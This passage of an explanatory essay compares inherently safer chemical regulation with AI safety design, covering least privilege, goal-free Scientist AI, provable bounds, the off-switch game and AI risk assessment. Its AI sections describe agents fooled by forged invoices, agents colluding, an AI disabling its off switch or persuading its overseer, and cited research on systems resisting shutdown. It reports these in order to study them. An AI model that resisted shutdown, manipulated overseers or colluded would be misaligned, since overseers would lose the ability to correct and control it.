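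According to ECHA, sales of the substances on the authorisation list fell by nearly half between 2010 and 2021, though other EU laws restricted some of the same substances. Some of the use may also have left Europe, because authorisation covers the use of a substance inside the EU but not its use in making imported goods. A German firm needs permission to plate taps with chromium trioxide, which causes cancer, but an importer can sell taps plated with it in another country, where factory workers breathe the fumes.

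### The American rule of 2024

In 2017, EPA first required refineries, chemical plants and paper mills to study safer technology. It removed the requirement in 2019 and brought back an expanded version in March 2024. The 2024 rule requires the study, which it calls a "safer technology and alternatives analysis," at refineries and chemical plants with processes in EPA's most closely regulated class.

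Some of them must also assess whether inherently safer designs are practicable and then put at least one protective measure in place. This group includes plants within a mile of another such plant, plants that have had a reportable accident since their last hazard review, and refineries that use hydrofluoric acid, a highly toxic chemical, to make petrol. The protective measure can be a blast wall rather than an inherently safer design, so even this rule doesn't force a plant to change its process.

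After the change of government in January 2025, EPA announced in March that it would reconsider the rule, and in February 2026 it proposed to end all these duties for existing plants. About 1,500 plants would no longer need to do the study, according to E&E News' *EPA targets Biden-era chemical accident prevention regs*. Only new processes would need a study, but the requirement would apply in every industry the programme covers. EPA would also collect firms' reasons for rejecting safer designs.

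The proposal does not repeal the 2024 rule until EPA makes it final. The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda lists the proposal as a proposed rule with no legal deadline. The law firm Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) describes most lawsuits over the rule's successive versions as "pending but dormant". Plants have until 10 May 2027 to comply with the duties on safer technology, so even if the rule survives, there will be no results by which to judge it in December 2026.

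### The objections to the federal rule

EPA's main argument against its own rule is cost. The plants with a duty to adopt a measure would spend about $209 million a year on studying and adopting safer technology. Accidents at these plants cost an average of $278 million a year from 2014 to 2023. The duties would have to prevent about 75% of accident costs to pay for themselves, and EPA knows of no data suggesting they would.

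The calculation is useful, but ten years is too short to reliably include the rare disasters that inherently safer design is mainly meant to prevent. Suppose there is also a 1 in 200 chance each year of an accident that kills 2,000 people. At $10 million a life, this adds $100 million to the average yearly cost, yet there is a 95% chance that no such accident would happen in ten years. With this included, the duties would have to prevent about 55% of the costs, which is still a lot to expect when a plant can comply by building a wall.

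The 662 plants with the strictest duties made up only about 6% of the 11,510 plants registered in 2023, but they had 91 of the 335 accidents that affected people or property off site, about six times as many per plant as the rest. These figures come from EPA and support the opposite conclusion to its further argument that the rule is aimed at the wrong plants because most of these accidents happened elsewhere.

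Reportable accidents at all plants fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, which EPA takes as a sign that existing programmes work. But *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that releases that injured or killed people rose by nearly 50% in recent years. Both may be true, since EPA counts only accidents involving listed substances held in large amounts, and the worst accidents can become more common while the total falls. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Administration Weakens Safeguards, Putting Millions of People at Risk* (2026) calls the injuries and deaths preventable, but does not show whether this rule would prevent them.

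EPA would prefer to act against individual plants after they have had accidents. It points out that 6 of the 43 refineries using hydrofluoric acid were responsible for 89% of that group's accident costs. Inspectors could save the other 37 a good deal of money by leaving them alone, but they would have needed to identify the six before the accidents. A past accident is a good predictor of another, as EPA says, but waiting for one does not protect people who live near a plant from its first accident.

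Many critics also object that workplace safety rules already address some of the same issues, according to Williams Mullen, a law firm. EPA warns that requiring firms to adopt safer options may discourage them from searching thoroughly. Replacing a hydrofluoric acid unit can cost from $50 million to $900 million, so a refinery that would have to act on a practicable alternative has a reason not to find one. This is a weakness of combining the duties to search and to adopt when the firm does its own study. An outside expert would have less reason to avoid an expensive option.

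Finally, EPA is concerned that a new process may bring dangers that nobody notices during the study. Unlike the dispute over cost, this concern applies to every law in the table, and there are cases to test it against.

### Substitutes that people came to regret

A regrettable substitution replaces a hazardous option with one that proves as bad or worse. Bisphenol A (BPA) is a chemical that mimics the hormone oestrogen. Paper makers used it in till receipts, where it develops the print when the paper is heated. In 2006 the American manufacturer Appleton Papers switched from BPA to bisphenol S (BPS) because of health concerns.

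BPA and BPS differ mainly in the short bridge that joins the two halves of each molecule. By 2005 Japanese researchers had published several laboratory studies in which BPS, like BPA, mimicked oestrogen. Researchers knew much less about BPS's effects on people than about BPA's, but a chemist who looked up the structure and the published tests would have had good reason to hesitate before replacing BPA with BPS.

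The law then encouraged more companies to make the same change. The EU limited BPA in receipts from January 2020, but the limit applied only to BPA, so firms could comply by using BPS, a close relative. As the date approached, sales of receipt paper containing BPS roughly doubled in a year. In 2023 ECHA identified BPS as a substance of very high concern because it harms reproduction and disrupts hormones.

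The replacement of CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) is a less clear case of regrettable substitution. HFCs contain no chlorine, so they don't destroy ozone as CFCs do, but people knew early on that they warm the climate. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that a kilogram of HFC-134a would cause 1,200 times as much warming over a century as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. Its figure for CFC-12, the coolant that HFC-134a mostly replaced, was 7,300. The substitute was therefore better for both the ozone layer and the climate, so calling it regrettable stretches the term.

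The HFCs that replaced CFCs caused more warming as the use of air conditioning grew, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase most of them down. The German company Foron had been selling household refrigerators cooled by propane and butane since 1993. Both gases are flammable, so they weren't suitable for every machine, but they could have replaced HFCs in many small ones much earlier. Governments had compared HFCs with CFCs but not with the other available refrigerants.

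### Smaller stocks and more deliveries

Using smaller containers can move a hazard from one group of people to another, even when the chemical stays the same. Dennis Hendershot, an American chemical engineer, compares a plant that receives chlorine in a 90-ton rail car with one that receives the same amount in ninety 1-ton cylinders. The cylinders are safer for people living a few miles away, but workers have to connect and disconnect a container ninety times instead of once, and each time they may break a seal or leave a valve open.

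Someone also has to fill the cylinders, as DPC Enterprises did near Festus, Missouri, where it transferred chlorine from rail cars into 1-ton containers and smaller cylinders for customers such as waterworks. In August 2002 a hose burst while a rail car was unloading, and the emergency valves didn't close properly. About 22 tonnes of chlorine escaped over three hours, and 63 people sought medical evaluation. No single cylinder at a customer's site could have leaked that much, but the customers' small stocks depended on a much larger stock near other people's homes.

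Keeping large stocks at every waterworks could still be worse, because one filling plant can serve hundreds of customers and may be easier to guard and inspect. But a review that covers only the customer's site counts the whole change as an improvement. A waterworks that makes its own weak bleach from salt avoids both the large stocks and the filling plant.

### The risk trade-off argument

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener examined such cases in *Risk versus Risk* (1995). Graham later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, and Wiener is a law professor at Duke University. They call the danger that a policy is meant to reduce the target risk, and any danger that the policy increases a countervailing risk. They classify countervailing risks by whether they involve the same kind of harm as the target risk and whether they fall on the same people.

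| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of harm | Risk offset: BPS replaces BPA in receipts | Risk transfer: chlorine accumulates at the filling plant |
| Different kind of harm | Risk substitution: HFCs warm the climate but spare the ozone layer | Risk transformation: substitutes for DDT poison farm workers |

The last case is the insecticide DDT, which persists for years and harmed birds. Some of the pesticides that replaced it break down faster but are far more poisonous to the people who spray them.

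Graham and Wiener think regulators overlook countervailing risks partly because each agency has a narrow job. An agency responsible for drinking water gets credit for removing a chemical from the water but isn't blamed if workers at the treatment plant then inhale something worse. The people who bear the new risk may have had no say. Graham and Wiener want regulators to compare the two risks by size, certainty, the number of people exposed and who those people are. They think it is better still to look for "risk-superior" options, which reduce both risks.

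The argument that safer options can introduce new hazards does not in general favour the existing technology, though critics of precaution often use it that way. *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (Rascoff and Revesz, 2002) pointed out that people who search for a regulation's harmful side effects should search equally hard for its beneficial ones. For example, a factory that stops using a toxic solvent may also reduce its risk of fire. EPA's 2026 proposal describes how a safer process might introduce new hazards, but not how it might remove hazards it was not chosen to address.

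Advocates of options analysis, such as Ashford and O'Brien, also reply that most bad substitutions come from looking at one substance at a time. An assessor who studies only BPA can find that it is dangerous and recommend a limit, but she has no reason to examine BPS unless she compares all the ways to print a receipt. An EPA study completed in 2014 made this kind of comparison, assessing BPA against 19 alternatives, and found none that was clearly safer. A shop can widen the comparison by considering what the receipt is for, and email it instead.

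The reply is persuasive for BPS and HFCs, because chemists knew enough about both at the time. It is also closer to Graham and Wiener's position than the dispute suggests, since finding a risk-superior option requires comparing several. But a comparison can only include known harms, so it would not by itself have ruled out CFCs in the 1930s.

### How well do screening tools catch bad substitutes?

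Primatech, a process safety firm that carries out the American analyses, says assessors should check that an alternative does not "inadvertently transfer risks elsewhere". This is sound advice, but a plant's safety team has little information about a filling station two hundred miles away and no authority over it.

European regulators now assess chemicals in groups to try to identify harmful substitutes that are structurally similar to the chemicals they replace. ECHA and national authorities examined 148 bisphenols together and concluded in 2022 that more than 30 needed restriction. A manufacturer who wants to replace BPA can therefore see that regulators have concerns about many other bisphenols too. Group assessment is less useful for identifying harmful substitutes with unfamiliar structures.

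The European Commission's framework for chemicals and materials that are Safe and Sustainable by Design, which it recommended in December 2022, is broader. It is voluntary and meant for researchers and companies that are still developing a product. They begin with design principles, such as using less material or avoiding hazardous substances. Then they assess four things:

1. the hazards of the chemical itself;
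2. the exposure of workers who make and process it;
3. the exposure of people and the environment when the product is in use;
4. the environmental effects over its whole life, from raw materials to waste.

They repeat the assessment as they learn more, starting with rough data.

The framework would handle the HFC case well because its fourth step covers both ozone loss and climate change. A company would have seen in one table that HFC-134a caused less warming than CFC-12 but more than propane, and that only propane was flammable.

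Whether the framework would have stopped BPS in 2006 depends on how carefully the company used it. The EU had not then officially classified BPS as harmful to reproduction, so an assessor who checked only official lists would have passed it at the first step, while one who also read the laboratory studies and compared the structures would not have. The framework encourages the more thorough approach, but a company that has already chosen its substitute may prefer to check only the lists, and nobody outside the company has to approve the result.

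Life-cycle assessment would probably have missed the chlorine danger at Festus. It adds up what a process normally uses and emits, so it would include the diesel used to transport ninety cylinders but not a hose that bursts once in many years. A company would need an accident analysis of the whole supply chain to identify that danger.

A tool can also favour the wrong chemical by treating missing data as evidence of safety. If an old solvent has failed one of ten toxicity tests and a new one has passed the only two run on it, the new one will look safer. GreenScreen, a hazard-rating method that many American firms use, has a separate grade for chemicals with too little data to rate. This prevents a company from claiming that the new solvent is safe when its safety is unknown.

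## What would an inherently safe AI design look like?

Chemists can remove a toxic liquid from a process, but it is less obvious what engineers would remove from an AI system. Suppose the pesticide factory buys an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, to order its supplies. The agent reads suppliers' emails, picks the best offers and pays the invoices from a bank account that holds £2 million. A convincing forged invoice could empty the account overnight.

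### What is the hazard?

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) borrows the idea of an inherent hazard from industrial safety. In an AI system, the hazard can lie in its capability, the goals it pursues when unsupervised, or the tools it can use. The purchasing agent could hurt the factory because it can process invoices, aims to get them paid, and has access to the account.

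*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, calls these three properties intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances. It claims that an AI system needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most loss-of-control accidents. The claim doesn't extend to misuse, because someone who wants to make a nerve gas already has a goal and the ability to act on it, and may lack only the chemistry knowledge that a question-answering system could provide.

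The four kinds of safety measure that chemical engineers distinguish also apply to the purchasing agent.

| Measure | Kind | What has to go right when a forged invoice arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the agent to ask before paying more than £5,000 | Procedural | The agent must follow the instruction |
| A second AI that checks every payment | Active | It must recognise the forgery |
| A £5,000 spending limit at the bank | Passive | The limit must still be in place |
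| An account that never holds more than £5,000 | Inherent | Nothing |

The small account caps the loss at £5,000 however clever the forgery is, though it doesn't prevent fraud. Filters and monitors still leave the agent with access to the £2 million, so they have to detect every attempt to take it.

Much the same applies to dangerous knowledge. A model trained to refuse questions about nerve gas still contains the knowledge, and someone may find a way around the refusal. Developers can reduce what there is to extract by leaving the relevant papers out of the training data, although a capable model might work out some of it from ordinary chemistry.

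Roel Dobbe argues in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that engineers can't make an AI system safe through choices about the model alone. He follows the safety engineer Nancy Leveson in defining a hazard as a state of the whole system that leads to an accident under the worst surrounding conditions. He gives the example of software that predicts crime. Even if engineers remove every bias from the model, police who already patrol some districts too heavily will make more arrests there, and those arrests become the data for the next model. His point also applies to the purchasing agent, since the same model is nearly harmless with £5,000 and dangerous with £2 million. So it makes sense to call an AI system inherently safer only for a particular hazard and use, as chemical engineers do with their processes.

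### An early borrowing from safety engineering

Researchers applied inherently safe design to machine learning before AI agents were common. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) took four safety strategies from older branches of engineering and looked for a machine learning counterpart to each. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) developed the comparison later that year in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, where they illustrate inherently safe design with an airship that contains no hydrogen.

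The hazard they had in mind was a misleading pattern in the training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model to recognise pneumonia in X-rays. Nurses take a portable X-ray machine to the sickest patients, so the model learns to treat that machine's pictures as a sign of pneumonia. It scores well until the hospital starts using the portable machine for everyone.

Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend models that people can read and inputs that cause or result from the condition being predicted. For example, a doctor who can see that a model relies on the type of machine can remove that input. They don't count a separate explanation of an unreadable model as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses. They admit that a readable model may score worse on the usual tests.

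The other strategies are safety margins, safe failure and procedures such as audits. A model can fail safely by giving no answer and passing the case to a person. Varshney and Alemzadeh sensibly recommend always sending rare combinations of features to a person, because a model's confidence is unreliable for cases unlike anything in its training data.

Their version of inherent safety suits a model with a few dozen inputs. Nobody can read a large language model as a list of rules. Even an agent with a readable rule for paying invoices could still pay a forged one. Later proposals therefore try to limit what a system can do, remove its goals, or prove that its behaviour has certain properties.

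### Limiting scope and permissions

The small bank account is an example of least privilege, the principle that a system should have only the permissions its task requires. Hendrycks and Mazeika list it among the design principles that safety-critical industries share, along with separation of duties, which means that no agent can misuse the system on its own.

Developers can also limit what an AI is able to do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests using a general AI without goals to generate training examples for a narrow AI. If developers choose a subject that doesn't teach the narrow AI to persuade people or break into computers, the narrow AI could be better than any human at designing drugs, for example, and still be unable to escape control by itself.

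Limiting where people use a system can also make it safer. In 2016 a Tesla driver in Florida died when his car, steering itself, failed to brake for a lorry crossing the road. American investigators found that the system was not designed to identify a crossing lorry and could not do so. Dobbe concludes that the maker should either redesign the vision system or restrict it to situations where its errors can't create a hazard. Restricting it to motorways without crossings would at least have removed the hazard that killed this driver.

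Agents with limited permissions can still do harm in combination. Suppose a second agent at the factory registers new suppliers but can't pay anyone, while the purchasing agent can pay only registered suppliers. Together they can send money to a stranger, which neither could do alone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that narrow agents with complementary skills might collude in this way if it served their goals. The two agents might also pay a stranger by accident if one forged email fooled both.

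The main objection to limits is that they make AI less useful. An agent that can't send emails can't chase a late delivery, and people buy agents largely because they can do many different things. A limit removes less of this usefulness when the danger is concentrated in a few tasks. If the purchasing agent makes 500 payments a month and only 10 exceed £5,000, the factory's accountant can make those 10 herself, in perhaps an hour or two, and leave the agent 98% of the work. But an agent that maintains a company's computer network needs powerful permissions for almost everything it does, so the company would have to give up most of the benefit to remove the hazard.

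Much useful work may not need an agent. Bengio and his colleagues point out that most scientific research stays within one field, and narrow systems have already predicted protein shapes without pursuing goals in the world.

### Removing the goals

The same 2025 paper proposes Scientist AI, a system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true but would have no goals. It consists of a world model, which generates theories about what causes what and gives each a weight, and an inference machine, which uses those weighted theories to answer questions.

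A theory's weight depends on how well it explains the data and how short it is. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight, so a theory that is 10 bits longer than an equally good rival counts for 1,024 times less. To answer a question, the inference machine averages over the theories:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory).

Suppose an engineer asks whether flushing a pipe with a new cleaning fluid will release toxic gas. One theory has a weight of 90% and puts the chance at 0.1%. Another has a weight of 10% and puts it at 40%. The system should answer

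0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.4 ≈ 4.1%.

A system that relied only on the best theory would have estimated 0.1%. The authors think ordinary training often produces this kind of overconfidence, because a model can fit the data equally well using a single explanation.

The design separates the world model from the inference machine because describing the world is often much simpler than answering questions about it. The rules of the board game Go fit on a page of computer code, but playing it well takes a large neural network. Developers can use the rules to generate as many practice games as their computing power allows. In the same way, the world model would generate examples to train the inference machine, which would then need less data from the real world.

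To keep goals out of the system, the designers start with how it learns from text. A language model learns to continue a supplier's email as the supplier would, which may mean imitating his wish to sell. Scientist AI would record that the supplier *wrote* "this solvent is harmless" and estimate separately whether the solvent *is* harmless. It would treat his wish to sell as one possible explanation for the email.

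The system would also learn only from a fixed dataset, with no reward for what happens after it answers. It would keep no memory between questions, because an agent needs some memory to follow a plan over weeks.

Even a system that only predicts can influence events. Suppose customers will rush to withdraw their money if the AI predicts that a bank will probably fail, and leave it there if the AI predicts that the bank is safe. Either forecast would prove accurate, so accuracy doesn't determine which one the system gives. The designers address this by asking how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody saw the answer. That question doesn't have two accurate answers, but the system's answer may be wrong once people have read it.

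### What has been built since

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop the design. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic November 2026 article, LawZero started with $40 million from donors and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first will be a guardrail, which estimates the chance that another AI's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, also reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a tool that fits onto existing models.

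A guardrail may be very useful, but it is an active safeguard, like the scrubber at the pesticide factory. The other company's agent keeps its goals and tools. The 2025 paper also proposed making the short-term guardrail by adapting an existing language model, although it recommended training the full system from scratch because existing models imitate people. If LawZero follows that plan, its first product will not test the idea of building an AI without goals.

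The main published advance is a mathematical argument. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, consider the part of the system that makes predictions, which they call the Predictor. They ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous one, meaning one that would lead to serious harm even when a guardrail based on its own predictions checks its answers. Their result is

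chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

The researchers group possible Predictors by how far their answers are from the correct probabilities. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

They expect *R* to be tiny because a major disaster would require many false reassurances that fit together. Suppose a disaster requires 20, and a randomly chosen Predictor has a 1 in 10 chance of giving each one. If the errors are independent, *R* is 1 in 100 billion billion. Even if training made dangerous Predictors a billion times more common, the chance of getting one would be at most 1 in 100 billion.

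But the errors may not be independent, as with the safeguards on the factory's tank. A hidden goal inside the network could cause all 20 false reassurances. If 1 in 1,000 Predictors had such a goal, *R* would be at least 1 in 1,000.

Bengio and colleagues reply that such a Predictor would still be rare, and that training does not reward the harm it would do. They also rule out choosing between versions of the Predictor by how well their published forecasts came true, since this could favour self-fulfilling forecasts. Their argument makes a small *C* plausible, but they have not measured it. LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them.

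The design is also unfinished. Bengio and colleagues say what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but don't give a complete algorithm for it. The 2025 paper acknowledged that researchers had tried its methods for weighing theories only on specialised problems, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems.

### Can users add the agency back?

A user can write a short program that turns a system that only answers questions into an agent. The program asks the system what a skilled hacker would type next, types the answer into a computer, adds the computer's response to the question and asks again. The system still has no goals or memory of its own, and the user has supplied both. Many users would have a strong commercial reason to build such agents for ordinary work, since an agent can sell goods or write software unattended.

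Bengio and his colleagues recognised this problem in 2025. They proposed that a second copy of Scientist AI should check each question and answer and block any that are too dangerous, but they said technical measures would not be enough without laws and treaties. Their 2026 argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the Predictor.

This is a serious limit, but removing the goals would still make the system easier to inspect. If the user has to write the goal and the loop into a program, other people can read them there, whereas nobody can reliably read a goal that a neural network picked up during training. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system. For example, a program might propose installing a software patch and the Predictor would forecast the consequences, but independent checks and operational controls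 would still be necessary. This arrangement would help an honest company a good deal, but it would do little to stop a criminal who had his own copy of the system and could leave out the checks.

### Proving bounds on behaviour

Engineers can sometimes prove that an AI system will stay within safe limits whatever its goals are. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to approaches that combine a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a specification of what must not happen; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

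Suppose an AI controls the pump that fills the pesticide factory's tank, which holds 100 cubic metres. According to the world model, the pump adds at most 2 cubic metres a minute, nothing else fills the tank, and the gauge is wrong by at most 1 cubic metre. The specification is that the tank must never overflow. A simple device lets the AI run the pump for the next minute only if the gauge reads 97 or less. The true level is then at most 98, and at most 100 a minute later. If the gauge reads more than 97, the pump stays off and the level can't rise. A tank that starts below 100 therefore never overflows, even if the AI tries to make it overflow.

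If the gauge can fail, the engineers can prove a bound on the probability instead. Suppose the chance that it is wrong by more than 1 cubic metre is at most 1 in 10 million in any given minute. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so the chance of an overflow that year is at most

525,600 × 0.0000001 ≈ 5%.

This bound holds even if the failures have a common cause, because adding their chances doesn't require the failures to be independent. But the bound is only as reliable as the figure for the gauge, which has to come from experience.

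Researchers have proved much less about large AI systems. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) found few formal guarantees for the most advanced ones. The most common kind of proof shows that a model's answer won't change if its input changes very slightly. For example, it can show that no tiny change to the pixels of one photograph will make a car's computer stop seeing the stop sign in it, but not that the computer will recognise other stop signs.

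Bengio and colleagues' 2026 theorem, a more recent attempt to bound the danger from a general system, is also relative to a model. It measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the available data, which may differ from what will happen. An ideal reasoner with the data available in 1960 might well have given CFCs a low probability of harm.

Critics can fairly object that world models are too crude to prove much about the dangers that worry people most. The equation for the tank is reliable because water levels follow simple rules. To prove that a chatbot will never persuade anyone to harm themselves, engineers would need equations for how people react to conversation and a precise definition of harm. The 2025 paper argues that a foolproof list of unacceptable behaviour would be impossibly long.

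Supporters can reply that a proof doesn't have to cover everything to be useful. Aviation regulators, for example, aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours rather than certainty. Bengio and his colleagues suggest blocking an action if it is likely enough to violate any plausible reading of the safety rules, and handing control to a simpler system with narrower limits. This reply is strongest for pumps, power grids and other machines with well-understood physics. For a general assistant, the approach would probably lead to either a weak guarantee or frequent refusals.

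### An AI that lets people switch it off

An AI system is corrigible if it does not resist when people correct it, retrain it or shut it down. This differs from Collingridge's term, the corrigibility of a decision. If the factory dismisses everyone who knew its suppliers, the decision to rely on the purchasing agent becomes hard to reverse, even if the agent never resists being shut down.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simple model to ask when an AI would have a reason not to disable its off switch. The AI wants whatever is best for its human overseer but doesn't know whether the action it is considering is good for her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let her decide.

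Suppose the action is worth +10 to the overseer with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

on average. If the overseer always knows which case is true, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The difference of 4 is the quasi-option value of letting her decide, just as the forest's owner gained by learning its value before clearing it.

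Now suppose the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

This is more than 2 as long as *e* is below 0.4, so the AI should defer even to an overseer who is wrong a third of the time.

The result depends heavily on how unsure the AI is. With the same pay-offs, if the action is more likely to be good than bad, deferring to the overseer is best only when the overseer's error rate is below the chance that the action is bad.

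| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect overseer | Error rate at which deferring stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

An overconfident AI will therefore defer too little. Suppose the true chance that an action is good is 60%, but the AI believes it is 99%, and the overseer is wrong 5% of the time. The AI calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.4, so it acts. At the true chance of 60%, acting is worth 2 and deferring 5.5. The overseer loses most from the AI's refusal to defer when she should have overruled it.

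The model also assumes that asking the overseer takes no time and causes no delay. If the time and delay amount to a loss of 4 per question, even a perfect overseer adds nothing at the 60% level. And the model assumes that switching off is harmless, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave doctors without either the old files or the new ones.

The most important assumption is that the AI's objective is to do what is best for the overseer. Suppose instead that it gets 10 from acting, whether or not the action is good for her. Deferring to a perfect overseer is then worth only 6 to the AI, because she will stop it 40% of the time. This gives the AI a reason to disable the switch, or to persuade her that the action is good.

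### When the AI learns the wrong goal

An AI system learns its goals from training, so developers can't directly install the right one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the end of the level, and the agent received a reward only for collecting it. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. The reward had been correct, but the agent had learned a different goal that produced the same behaviour in training.

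An AI could learn to accept correction in the same misleading way. Suppose developers reward it for stopping whenever they press the off switch, but they press it only during short, unimportant tasks. The AI may learn to stop only when little is at stake, and the developers wouldn't discover this until they tried to interrupt something important. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which AI systems resisted shutdown when they had not finished their objectives.

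Supporters of corrigibility can reply that this is why it is worth pursuing. If developers expect to get some goals wrong, they need an AI that lets them try again, and accepting correction may be easier to teach than all of human values. Developers can also press the off switch during important tasks and reward the AI for stopping. This should help, but they can't test every situation in which the AI might resist.

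The factory can limit how much depends on the answer by keeping the off switch out of the purchasing agent's reach. The accountant can stop the agent without its cooperation if she can close the account at the bank and the agent has no access to the bank's controls or to more than £5,000. This protection weakens as AIs get better at persuading the people who can stop them.

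## Can AI systems be screened by design instead of by estimated risk?

The accountant knows that a £5,000 account limits the factory's loss to £5,000, however often the purchasing agent goes wrong. Developers and regulators of general AI systems have a harder decision, because one system can reach thousands of users at once and no single account limits the damage. Some researchers want to give them a probability on which to base that decision, as in the chemical industry.

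### How far risk assessment has come

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 (2025) call for risk assessments of the most capable AI systems. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop of 22 experts, such rules mostly don't specify how to assess risk, and the probabilistic methods used in other dangerous industries are of limited use for these systems.

Developers have mostly worked without probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how they set thresholds for what a model can do, test whether it reaches them, and attach safeguards to each threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded these policies partly on whether they state in numbers how much risk the developer accepts. One developer scored 10% on the criterion for a partly numerical statement and 0% on the criterion for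 a fully numerical one.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* proposes much the same calculation as the one for the factory's tank. For each scenario, analysts multiply the frequency of attempts by the chance of success and the resulting harm. Suppose criminals attempt a fraud 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim £500,000. The expected loss is £10 million a year. If an AI system raises the success rate to 3% and changes nothing else, the expected loss rises by £5 million a year.

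*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and calls the results tentative. Its researchers collected estimates from human experts and also used language models to simulate experts, which would make the method cheaper to repeat. But simulated experts may all make the same mistake if they run on the same model, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten people.

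Cyberattacks suit this method because analysts have decades of records and a standard way to break an attack into steps. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that the method fails for loss of control. There is no agreed list of the steps by which people would lose control of an AI system, no such catastrophe has happened, and tests of whether a model is inclined to cause one are immature.

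A clean record is only weak evidence of low risk. Developers who have run such systems for three years without a catastrophe can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one a year. Wasil and colleagues suggested, as an illustration, that developers should keep the chance of widespread loss of control below 1 in 100,000. Developers would need about 300,000 deployments without a catastrophe to demonstrate this from experience alone.

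*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that people can't list all the relevant events for the most advanced AI, so probabilities lose much of their meaning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers known dangers as varied as cyberattacks, biological weapons, job losses and threats to human autonomy, and a single estimate of total risk would have to put all of these on one scale. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats how to define an acceptable level of risk that reflects actual harm as an unsolved problem.

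For now, risk estimates are most useful for familiar kinds of misuse. A developer can use them to decide which fraud safeguard to fund first, but not to show that a general agent is safe.

### Constraints instead of probabilities

Carlucci and colleagues borrow another approach from aviation and other dangerous industries. They identify the states a system must never enter and make avoiding each one a requirement. Dobbe, who recommends the same approach, lists what anyone controlling a system needs: a goal that includes the safety limits, a way to affect the system, a way to observe it, and an accurate picture of how it works.

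Dobbe's example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials used a risk-scoring system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Some families lost their homes. Dobbe argues that the analysis of the system should have included what a false accusation does to a family. An official could have seen the need for a proper appeal without knowing how often the system would be wrong.

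Carlucci and colleagues studied a typical AI developer that uses an agent to write its own software. Among the eight dangerous states they list is one in which the developer depends on the agent so heavily that it can't safely shut it down or return to an earlier version. They derive three requirements:

- The developer must not build in dependencies that prevent rollback or shutdown.
- If such a dependency appears anyway, the developer must restore the ability to stop the agent before it does any more work that affects safety.
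- If the delay has already caused harm, the developer must cut the agent off by other means, such as its network connection, and redesign the system before using it again.

The developer's engineers can test the first requirement by switching the agent off and seeing what stops working. They may find that a program the agent started is still running, or that an old password still works after they have withdrawn the agent's permissions.

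Another dangerous state is an agent acting faster than people can notice and respond. Suppose it makes 200 changes an hour and a reviewer needs three minutes for each. Without estimating how many changes are harmful, the developer can calculate that it needs ten reviewers or must slow the agent to a tenth of its speed.

Safeguards can also weaken together. The same managers set the rules for the programmers, the agent, the code reviewers and the monitors. If they relax those rules to save time, all four checks weaken, much as the power cut at the chemical factory disabled both the alarm and the operator. A new model can also suddenly make the safeguards inadequate, because engineers designed them for a less capable one.

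In developers' published policies, Carlucci and colleagues found an official with authority to allow internal use of a model before its audit was complete, but nobody named with authority to restrict its use. Developers may have such a person without saying so, but outsiders can't check.

Their analysis relies on public documents, so it doesn't show that these problems occur at any real company. They also don't rank the dangers, because they have no data on how often each would arise or how bad it would be. A manager who can make only one repair therefore learns less from their list than from the rankings in the ammonia exercise.

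### Three ways to supply an AI system

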